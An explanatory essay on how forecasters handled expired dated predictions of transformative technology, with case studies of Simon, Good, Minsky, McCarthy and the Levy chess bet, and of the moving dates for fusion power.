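# What forecasters did when their dated predictions of transformative technology expired

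## What is an expired forecast, and how can its author respond?

A dated forecast is a claim that a stated event will happen, or probably will, by or around a stated time. Since the 1950s scientists, companies and futurists have made such forecasts about thinking machines, power from nuclear fusion and molecular nanotechnology (machinery that would build things atom by atom), and many of the dates have passed. In a well-known example, Herbert Simon, a social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told a conference banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957 that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed the talk, which was joint work with the computer scientist Allen Newell. In November 1967 no machine was close to winning the title.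 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997 (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020), almost thirty years after the deadline.

A forecast has expired when its deadline has passed or when the event arrives well before the predicted date. If someone predicts a machine for 2060 and it arrives in 2025, the forecast is off by more years than Simon's was, but in the opposite direction.

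### The parts of a dated forecast

A complete dated forecast has a milestone, a resolution criterion, a date and a probability, and sometimes a condition. Most later arguments about a forecast start because its author left out one of these parts or stated it vaguely.

The milestone is the event that the forecast predicts. Simon's phrase about the chess champion could mean the holder of the title or the strongest player. The two readings gave different answers in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov outside the title cycle, but no computer has ever held the title. This ambiguity gets little attention because 1967 was far too early on either reading. But one of Simon's three other predictions that evening was that a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value. Extracts from the talk on Conversable Economist show him mentioning that the ILLIAC computer in Illinois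 was already composing, and that a competent judge had called the results aesthetically interesting. Whether this milestone was ten years off or nearly reached already depends on which critics count, and how many of them.

A resolution criterion is the test, fixed in advance, that settles whether the milestone has arrived. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, describe a demanding standard for it called the clairvoyance test, under which someone who could see the future perfectly should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. They had asked experts whether various countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons, with the declaration supported by at least one verifiable test explosion. Even this careful wording left room for argument about India, which had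 exploded a device in 1974 but held back from an open weapons policy until its tests of 1998. One could reasonably call it a nuclear power all along. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the five-year forecasts with India counted as a declared power from the start, and the average scores did not change. Rescoring in this way is a sensible step before spending much time on what a criterion meant.

The date in a forecast can be vague. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which might mean twenty years or thirty-five. Muehlhauser (2016) found the line while studying old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. A forecast can also lack a probability, as Simon's did. He said only that things "will" happen, which a reader could take as near-certainty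 or as the looser confidence of a banquet speech.

Conditions are the part of a forecast that people most often leave out when they quote it. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. But his guess applied only if such a brain would be built within a hundred years at all, which he thought only "odds on". Simon's clause about the rules works the same way. If officials had barred a computer strong enough to win, his forecast would have been void rather than wrong. No computer was strong enough in 1967, so the clause does not rescue his forecast. But he stated it in the original text, where anyone can check it, whereas many conditions, especially continued funding, are added only after the deadline.

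### Most likely year, even odds and near-certainty

Even a forecaster who writes down all the parts may have more than one date. Suppose that at the end of 2030 an engineer spreads her expectations for some new machine over the coming years like this:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 4% | 4% |
| 2032 | 8% | 12% |
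| 2033 | 12% | 24% |
| 2034 | 8% | 32% |
| 2035 | 6% | 38% |
| 2036 | 4% | 42% |
| 2037 | 3% | 45% |
| 2038 | 3% | 48% |
| 2039 | 2% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50% | |

Her modal date, the single most likely year, is 2033. Her median date, by which she gives the machine a 50% chance of having arrived, is the end of 2039. The median is six years later because the machine cannot arrive before 2031 but has no latest possible date, so her probability extends much further after 2033 than before it.

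She thinks it 76% likely that 2033 will end with no machine. If it does, a critic who says she "predicted 2033" will be giving her mode correctly but misrepresenting her opinion. She could also mislead readers herself, by putting 2033 on the cover of her book and mentioning her median, 2039, only after 2033 has passed without a machine. And anyone who compares the mode she gave one year with the median she gave the next will see a six-year delay, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

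Something close to this happened with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, had already slipped to 2028, and that the scenario stayed with 2027 partly because that was still his modal year. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* the group later complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. (The median really had moved as well, which can't have helped.)

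A forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by her median date. If she is well calibrated, she should expect about half of her median dates to pass without the event, so a single miss is unremarkable. But only about one in twenty of the dates to which she gave 95% should pass this way. When one does, she was either unlucky or overconfident, and most people will reasonably suspect overconfidence first because it is common.

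The usual scoring rules are lopsided in the same way. The Brier score squares the gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 90% forecast that fails, which scores 0.81. A failed 95% forecast would score about 0.90. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the outcome of one such forecast tells us very little about the person who made it. How far a miss should move the forecaster's next date is a separate calculation that depends on what else she thought possible.

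Early arrivals belong on this scale too. The engineer gave her machine a 4% chance of appearing in 2031, so if it does, that should count against her forecast much more than if 2033 passes without it.

### Four responses

In another invented case, a roboticist in 2030 gives a 90% chance that by the end of 2035 shops will sell a robot that can cook dinner, unaided, in an ordinary kitchen. When 2035 ends, no shop sells one. She can respond in roughly four ways.

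- Acknowledgement means saying that the forecast missed, or paying the bet made on it. "I gave it 90% by 2035, and it hasn't happened."
- Revision means keeping the same claim and giving it a new date or probability. "I now expect the cooking robot by 2041."
- Reinterpretation means changing, after the fact, what the claim meant, what it was conditional on, or what counts as success. "I was assuming that the ministry would go on paying for the research, and it stopped in 2032."
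- Abandonment means dropping the claim, or ceasing to give dates for it, with or without saying so. "I don't put years on household robots any more."

A forecaster can combine these responses. "I was wrong about 2035, and I now say 2041" is both acknowledgement and revision, and it gives a listener the new forecast along with a reason to discount it a little. Revision alone might be a slide that shows 2041 and doesn't mention 2035, which a newcomer would take for a first forecast. A forecaster who lost funding in 2032 can reinterpret and revise at once, by arguing that the time without money doesn't count and moving the date later by the same amount. Silent abandonment is the hardest response to document, because the only evidence is that the forecaster stops giving dates.

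Reinterpretation is sometimes honest, because a forecast's wording doesn't fully determine what its author meant. The roboticist may really have had the funding in mind in 2030. A useful test is whether she would have accepted the new reading had the outcome gone the other way. Suppose the ministry had stopped paying in 2032 and the robots had reached the shops in 2034 anyway. If she would have turned down the credit because the forecast's condition had failed, the condition was probably part of the claim all along. If she would have taken the credit, she added the condition afterwards to save the forecast.

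The test needs a slight change when the new reading makes the forecast easier to fulfil, for example if she now argues that a robot cooking in her own laboratory's test kitchen is good enough. Imagining the robots in the shops doesn't help here, because anything that counts as a success under the stricter reading also counts under the easier one. We can instead imagine that a colleague had bet her that nothing of the kind would happen before 2040. The question is then whether she would have expected the colleague to pay because of the test kitchen, and whether she would have paid if she had been on the other side of the bet.

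This test resembles a corrective for bias that Lord, Lepper and Preston proposed in *Considering the opposite* (1984). They traced several biases in social judgement to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs, and suggested getting people to consider the opposite. The test's weakness here is that it relies on imagining a different outcome, and the person best placed to say what would have followed has a reputation at stake. Anything written before the deadline is better evidence. Critics should take the test too. Someone who counts the lack of a machine in 2033 as a failure for the engineer should be willing to say that a machine that year would have been a success for her, not a lucky guess.

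### Why long-range forecasts are hard to judge

With a single famous forecast one can usually work out what happened. It is much harder to say how good long-range forecasts are in general. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, went looking for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and came back with mostly a list of reasons why there was little to learn from it. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotal. People who think long-range forecasting works list old forecasts that look prescient, and people who think it doesn't list the flops. (Simon's chess champion has this problem too. People repeat it largely because it failed, so nobody can get a failure rate by counting forecasts like it.)

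Vague wording is the most basic obstacle to judging an old forecast. Some forecasts are precise enough to check, such as one from 1972 that the carbon dioxide concentration would be 380 parts per million by 2000, and one from 1977 that the average American car would do 27 to 29 miles per gallon by then. Others are not. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a program that does well on IQ tests but can do nothing else would qualify. Another forecast from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the growth of the internet could make this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even precise wording may not be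 enough. A forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found only two sources, neither of which had a figure for 2000.

A forecaster can get around vague wording by writing down the loose claim, naming a judge, and forecasting the judge's verdict, according to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's earlier posting of the review. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question on whether certain devices for "low-energy nuclear reactions" would be shown to work by the end of 2018. Two named people were to settle the question, and a panel of three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. But such a forecast is partly about the judges' psychology, and the judges may be unwilling or unavailable when the time comes.

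Missing probabilities do as much damage. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the result is excellent if they gave each one a 50% chance and terrible if they gave each one 90%. In most of the exercises Muehlhauser looked at, forecasters gave no confidence level or used words like "likely". Open Philanthropy's footnotes recount that in 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. When a 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27% chose twenty years or less. Muehlhauser notes in his study of AI forecasts that nobody seems to have asked them how sure they were.

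Long-range forecasts also usually lack a baseline for comparison, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend or a poll of educated people from the same year. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the forecaster's effort added anything, because a forecaster can build a good record from easy questions, such as whether world population will exceed five billion in ten years. Incentives to check the forecasts were weak too. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to evaluate them.

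Open Philanthropy paid for an evaluation of more than 400 old forecasts, which shows how judging a forecast years later can go wrong. The evaluators treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the set of large antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the evaluators marked the forecast as wrong by thirteen years, even though the description was true in 1985. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

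Tetlock and colleagues have since made more progress, because in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked forecasters precise questions and collected numerical answers. By 2022 the 25-year forecasts could be scored. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else (lower is better). On border changes and secessions they had no edge (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in the first year and 34 in the second, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The results suggest that 25-year forecasts are not hopeless, at least on questions like these. But these forecasters could look at which countries had already built bombs and which borders had already moved, while someone predicting the date of the first thinking machine has no earlier cases to look at.

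## What did the first AI researchers do when their dates passed?

Simon's ten-year deadline passed on 14 November 1967. Besides his prediction about chess, he had made three others on behalf of himself and Newell. He had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value", and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. His response is unusually well documented because he lived until 2001 and people kept asking him about the predictions.

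The argument began in 1958, long before the deadline, when the mathematician Richard Bellman, in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, advised would-be prophets to follow a "Principle of Optimism" and never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. Bellman particularly disliked their talk of machines that think, learn and create, because they hadn't defined those words. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Simon and Newell replied that they meant exactly what people mean when they use the same words about human behaviour. The 1957 talk therefore can't be defended by reading those words loosely.

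### How Simon marked his own predictions

In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine Omni, Stewart (1994) asked Simon about all the rosy predictions that AI researchers had made. Simon reviewed his own four predictions and concluded that all but the one about chess had come true within the ten years, but the wording of the 1957 predictions doesn't support that conclusion.

Simon now remembered predicting that a computer would prove a significant theorem. He had left out the words "discover" and "new", which made the prediction hard to fulfill. Logic Theorist, which Simon and Newell wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955, found proofs for theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, but those theorems were decades old. The program was also running before the talk, so it can't be what Simon was predicting. He named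 no new theorem from the ten years that followed. A 1997 mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, offers the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra that a computer solved in 1996. That would make the prediction 29 years late. If the Robbins problem is too minor to count, a later candidate is from May 2026, when, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane.

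For the music, Simon relied on the ILLIAC Suite and the Computer Cantata, which Hiller and Isaacson composed with a computer at the University of Illinois. He had played records of them to several professional musicians without saying what they were, and the musicians told him the music was aesthetically interesting. Concealing the source made this quite a good test, but the one he set in 1957 required critics to find "considerable aesthetic value" in the music, not just a few musicians of his choosing to find it interesting. On the 1994 reading, the prediction had more or less come true before he made it, since the talk itself mentioned that a competent judge had approved of the ILLIAC's music. AI programs now write music in almost any style on request, so the prediction has probably come true in some form, but nobody can say in which year because Simon didn't name a panel of critics.

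Simon allowed that one could "quibble about the word most" in his prediction about psychology, but there are stronger grounds for objecting. Gigerenzer and Goldstein went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, and found few papers or symposia from the 1960s on computer simulation. The Center owned a computer, but as late as 1969 nobody there had used it to simulate thinking. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went to debugging and maintenance. Simon and his colleagues tried to recruit younger psychologists at his own university to the new approach, but he recalled that most of them stuck "as close to classical Behaviorism as they dared".

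Computer models of the mind caught on only when personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he found their account of the slow uptake convincing, which is hard to reconcile with a prediction that came true by 1967. The idea that thinking is a kind of computation later became commonplace. But Fernand Gobet, a former colleague, writes in his obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)* that by the end of Simon's life his style of theory was losing ground, first to neural-network models and then to neuroscience. Simon credited himself with three of the four predictions, but on the original wording at most one (the music, judged generously) had come true by the deadline.

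### Was the chess prediction only a small error?

Simon did admit that his chess prediction was wrong. Three years before Deep Blue's win, he told Stewart that he had been off "by a factor of four", and that a computer would need 40 years to become world champion, not 10. Counted from 1957, that gives 1997, the year Deep Blue won. He deserves some credit for the revised date, but it was a much easier forecast by then because programs had been beating some of the top human players since the late 1980s.

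He also offered what he called an alibi, that he had expected such an exciting field to attract far more work on chess programs than it did. But he stated this condition only after the deadline. In the extracts on Conversable Economist, Simon based the predictions on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", meaning the speed in 1957. The only exception he made for chess there concerned the rules of competition. If a small team had produced a champion in 1965 without any rise in effort, Simon would probably have accepted the credit.

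After Deep Blue won, he conceded less. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared in print. Simon gave him the reference and added, in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". In the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. ("Some people never seem to learn," he wrote, so he evidently knew how this would sound.)

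Gobet remembers Simon as pleased in 1997 that events had vindicated his prediction, and quick to say that 30 years rather than 10 was "a rather small error factor". But the full time from the prediction in November 1957 to May 1997 was thirty-nine and a half years. The machine was about 30 years late, and The New York Times (2001) correctly used that figure in its obituary of Simon for the time since the predicted date. Either Simon or Gobet seems to have confused the delay with the total.

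Even with the right number, the defence is weak. Judging forecasts by ratios is reasonable, since an error of five years matters more in a ten-year forecast than in a fifty-year one. But when I. J. Good stated his uncertainty as a ratio in 1959, he allowed himself a factor of one and a half. If Simon had allowed himself a factor of four in either direction, his forecast would have been that a computer would become chess champion some time between 1960 and 1997, a range few people could have planned around.

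The small factor also does nothing to show that he had good grounds for saying ten years. Hans Berliner, a chess player who later wrote a thesis on computer chess with Simon on his committee, had read the articles about the program behind the prediction. He recalls in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he laughed, because he saw nothing resembling even master-level play. Simon himself conceded to Stewart that a ten-year-old had beaten the program. ("A pretty bright one, I should add.")

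When Berliner raised the prediction with him in later years, Simon gave a different defence, that such predictions were important for science because they "galvanized the field" towards important goals. That may be a good reason to make a prediction, but listeners then need to know that it is meant to motivate people and is not the speaker's honest estimate. The defence also undermines the excuse that too few people worked on computer chess, because if the prediction was meant to draw them in, it failed at that too. George Baylor, one of Simon's students, knew that Simon would have preferred him to stay with chess, and thought Simon was "stuck with" what he had said in 1957.

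Simon had also expected the winning program to choose its moves somewhat as people do, and Gobet says he was disappointed that Deep Blue had won by brute force. In public, Simon disputed that brute force explained the win. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), which he wrote with Toshinori Munakata, doesn't mention the 1957 prediction. They argued that doubling the machine's speed in the year before the match had let it look only a fraction of a move further ahead, so most of its improvement must have come from better chess knowledge.

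### Good's moving date

Good's guess of 1959 was the first of four that he published in eleven years. Muehlhauser tracked them down:

| Published | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | A machine able to design better machines, and an explosive development in science | 1978 | 16 |
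| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any human in every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" by the end of the century | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | 14 to 34 |

Over eleven years, his central date slipped by fifteen, from 1979 to 1994, so by the end he expected a longer wait than he had at the start. The change of milestone might explain some of this, because an ultraintelligent machine is harder to build than a useful artificial brain. But he probably didn't think the two were many years apart, because in 1959 he already expected a good enough machine to design a better one, and an "explosion" to follow.

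In some ways Good was a better forecaster than Simon. He moved his dates while they were still in the future, and he usually said how uncertain he was, even about the price, which he put in 1962 at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He was still wrong every time. No such machine existed by 1978 or the end of the century, or by 1989 and 2004, when his ranges ended.

The failed forecast that Good made in 1965 is the easiest to excuse, because "more probable than not" could mean 55%, and a 55% forecast that fails has a Brier score of only about 0.30. His 1970 range is harder to score, because "give or take 10 years" could mean the limits of what he thought possible or only the most likely period. In the passages that Muehlhauser quotes, Good doesn't mention his earlier dates, so someone who read only the 1970 forecast wouldn't have learned that in 1962 he had given the date as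 1978.

### Which of the famous quotations are real?

Besides the 1957 talk, people often quote Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The quotation is accurate, but Muehlhauser argues that it sounds more extreme out of context, because Simon immediately added that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. These included manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

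This passage softens Simon's forecast about employment in 1980, but not his forecast about what machines would be able to do. Comparative advantage is about who should do which job, and it can leave work for people even if machines are better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does well to leave him the typing. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes another statement of Simon's from 1960 that is hard to read as modest. Simon said that machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

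Simon was still making part of the argument after the twenty years had passed. Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, reported a talk in which Simon said that automating a college professor had proved much easier than automating a bulldozer operator, which fits his 1960 list quite well. Simon also said, mainly about robots, that the picture had been "oversold a little bit" for the short run. Staples does not report any mention of 1980.

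Minsky's 1967 forecast is also genuine, since he published it himself. He wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and that few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. Even if a generation is thirty-five years, the forecast expired in 2002. His 1961 statement was more careful. He said machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and the word "may" makes that forecast very difficult to prove wrong.

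The most extreme quotation is doubtful. In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied this in a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up".

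Minsky had an obvious motive to disown the Life quotation, but there are good reasons to believe him and not to count it among his predictions. Muehlhauser found that Darrach had misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and written that the robot could travel about the moon for months on its own when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that his group never gave Darrach a demonstration, because they were changing computers during his visit. It would also be odd for Minsky to shorten his forecast from "a generation" in 1967 to as little as three years in 1970 with nothing to explain the change.

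Minsky said later that around 1970 he had really agreed with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. That may be hindsight, since the earliest version of McCarthy's remark that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977. McCarthy told a reporter then that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". He may have been as hopeful as anyone earlier, because the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

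"Five to 500 years" is a fair way of saying that nobody knows when the necessary ideas will come, but by giving so wide a range McCarthy came close to abandoning the forecast. Counted from 1977, it runs from 1982 to 2477, and he didn't say how he would spread his probability over it. At a conference in 2006 he acknowledged the original mistake, saying that the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its start, had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

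### The Levy bet

At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a large computer of the time, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..." In 1968, McCarthy made a bet that did have a date.

In August 1968, at an AI conference in Edinburgh, John McCarthy lost a game of chess at a cocktail party to David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion. McCarthy remarked that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. By Levy's account in *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he offered to bet McCarthy £500 (then $1,250) that he was wrong. Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, took half of the bet. Seymour Papert of MIT and Edward Kozdrowicki of the University of California, Davis, joined later, and by then the total had more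 than doubled, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*. Levy would lose if a program beat him in a match within the ten years.

Levy wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, that until 1977 there seemed no point in a formal match because no program was good enough. This also shows how far programs were in 1967 from becoming the world champion Simon had predicted. The programs then improved, and in August and September 1978 Levy played CHESS 4.7, which ran on a Cyber 176 mainframe, at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. He won the match and the bet.

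So many people asked Levy whether the losers had paid that he answered in a computer chess newsletter in February 1979. McCarthy, Michie and Papert had all paid "promptly and with good sportsmanship". Kozdrowicki had not, despite Levy's repeated calls and letters. Three acknowledgements out of four is a good rate for expired forecasts, in large part because the forecasts were bets. Everyone could see who had won in Toronto, so the losers could not reinterpret the result, and Levy had good reason to pursue payment.

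Levy was right about the ten years, but he was overconfident about what machines would never do. In 1974 he bet the team behind a program called CHAOS $100 that within a year they couldn't get a computer to play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly for both sides. They paid up, and admitted that it was so difficult they hadn't started. The programmer Ken Thompson remembers Levy saying in a bar at the same tournament that computers couldn't play even simple endgames "and they never will". Thompson went to his room, did some calculations, and concluded that a computer could solve the ending completely by working out a table of every position. Levy dismissed the idea, but Thompson spent about ten years working on it.

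In 1977, "being rather greedy", as he put it, Levy made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, who co-wrote the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy staked a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and about a year later he heard that he owed Arlazarov the Scotch.

His opinion of the machines changed too, even though he had been winning. In an Omni interview reproduced in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was asked about Good's suggestion that a computer could one day be world champion. Levy answered that ten years earlier he would have said "Nonsense", but now he was absolutely sure of it. He won a second, five-year bet against the program Cray Blitz in 1984, then lost 4–0 to Carnegie Mellon's Deep Thought in 1989.

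A computer took twenty-one years to beat Levy, not the ten McCarthy had predicted. McCarthy was off by a factor of about two and Simon by a factor of four, but McCarthy's prediction involved an easier opponent. Kasparov lost to a computer only eight years after Levy did.

### What did the rest of the field do?

Michie did not yet know the outcome of his half of the bet when he wrote *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Nature, 1973). The paper reported the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists on when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Of those polled, 27% said twenty years or less, 32% said between twenty and fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, the median answer was about 2014.

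This is much longer than Simon's twenty years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median was further off than in almost all later surveys, although one might expect people in 1972 to have been more hopeful, since they had seen fewer decades of disappointment. However, AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says very little about how the poll worked, and it isn't clear that he ran it himself. There is also no earlier poll for comparison. The respondents may have learned from the 1960s, or most of them may never have shared the founders' optimism.

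The early forecasts that survive probably make the field look more hopeful than it was, because sceptics had less reason to publish dates. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how soon human-level machines would come. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines outsmarting people and taking over was "a long way in the future" and might never happen.

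After about 1973, AI researchers kept working, but even the optimists stopped saying when they would finish. The histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to middle 1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was and to be careful not to overpromise. One collection of published forecasts contains only three for human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolations of computer power. In the terms used here, this was mostly silent abandonment.

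They also turned to building expert systems, programs with a specialist's knowledge of one narrow subject. Michie reported in 1973 that DENDRAL, a program for identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, was already beating postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compound. By 1986 a program called R1 was configuring customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, and saving it an estimated $40 million a year. A customer could check a claim of that kind within months. The shift to expert systems also left hardly anyone trying to answer the old question of when a machine would match a person at every kind of task.

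Historians disagree about the popular account that governments lost patience when the forecasts failed, and that the field went through its first "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980. The evidence for it includes lost funding. A panel's damning 1966 report ended American funding for machine translation, and the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council led to deep cuts in Britain. American military money for basic AI research also became harder to get. But Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 its "boomtimes".

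Haigh goes further in his column in Communications of the ACM and argues that there was no first winter. By his count, SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. He also doubts that Lighthill's report had much effect on American funding. The Research Council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing support from Michie's laboratory, and the US Congress was restricting military research more because of Vietnam than because of AI.

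Membership figures measure interest in a field, which can grow even while its leading laboratories lose money. Haigh accepts that those laboratories may have suffered, and suspects that their experience shaped the whole story because their researchers later wrote the memoirs. But given his numbers, it is hard to argue that failed predictions drove people away from AI.

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, when senior researchers held a panel to warn that expectations were too high again. Drew McDermott, the moderator, described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. Historians agree that this slump did happen, at the end of the decade. It followed a bubble in expert systems, whose promoters had mostly promised useful commercial products and had seldom predicted when a machine would be as intelligent as a person.

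## Why has the date for fusion power kept moving?

After about 1973, most AI researchers stopped predicting when a machine would match a person. Fusion scientists kept giving dates for a power plant, partly because they were asking governments to pay for one, so their forecasts are easier to follow from one decade to the next.

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the sun. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. This fuel must reach about 100 million degrees and stay hot and dense long enough to react. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container can hold. Most researchers confine the plasma with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others fire lasers at a small pellet of fuel so that it implodes and burns before it flies apart.

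A forecast of "fusion" can refer to any of three milestones. The nearest is energy gain in an experiment, in which the fuel releases more energy than the experimenters put into it. A demonstration plant would feed electricity to the grid but need not make money. A commercial plant would have to compete with other sources of electricity.

These milestones are a long way apart. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, achieved energy gain in December 2022, and its best shot since released 8.6 megajoules. The physicist John Holdren estimates in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026) that this energy could have generated about an eightieth of the electricity the shot used. The laser fires about twice a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies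 electricity to a grid.

### The early dates

In February 1968, David Rose of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told Science News that full-scale development of fusion could begin within five years, and that it might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. That would put fusion power on the grid between about 1993 and 2003. The magazine's heading was "Power within 30 years", five years shorter than Rose's upper estimate. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprinted the item half a century later.

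Post (1971), a physicist at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, was more hopeful. In *Fusion*, he called his predictions "those of an optimist, but I hope not those of a fool". He thought the first applications of fusion power could come in the 1980s.

Official dates moved as well. Most of the dates below come from Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), which covers four decades of congressional reports on the American programme.

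| Year | Official American date for a demonstration plant | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1974 | Mid-1990s | More than 20 |
| 1974 | Late 1990s | About 24 |
| 1976 | 2005 to 2010 | 29 to 34 |
| 1980 | About 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | 2025 | 35 |
| 2000 | None | |

By 2000 the Department of Energy had stopped setting a date and let the pace depend on scientific progress. This counts as abandonment in the sense used here, although the department was open about it.

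After sixty years of hearing such promises, Turchi (2022) suggests in *Fusion power's future* that the reactor is always as many years away as the research programme is old. The American programme began in 1951, so this rule of thumb gives 23 years for 1974 and 39 for 1990, quite close to what officials said. It fails for 1980, and today it would give 75 years, while Turchi says only that a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away. Repeatedly postponing the date can be rational if each failure is evidence that the problem is harder than expected, but a forecaster who reasons that way should explain that reasoning.

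### Is fusion always thirty years away?

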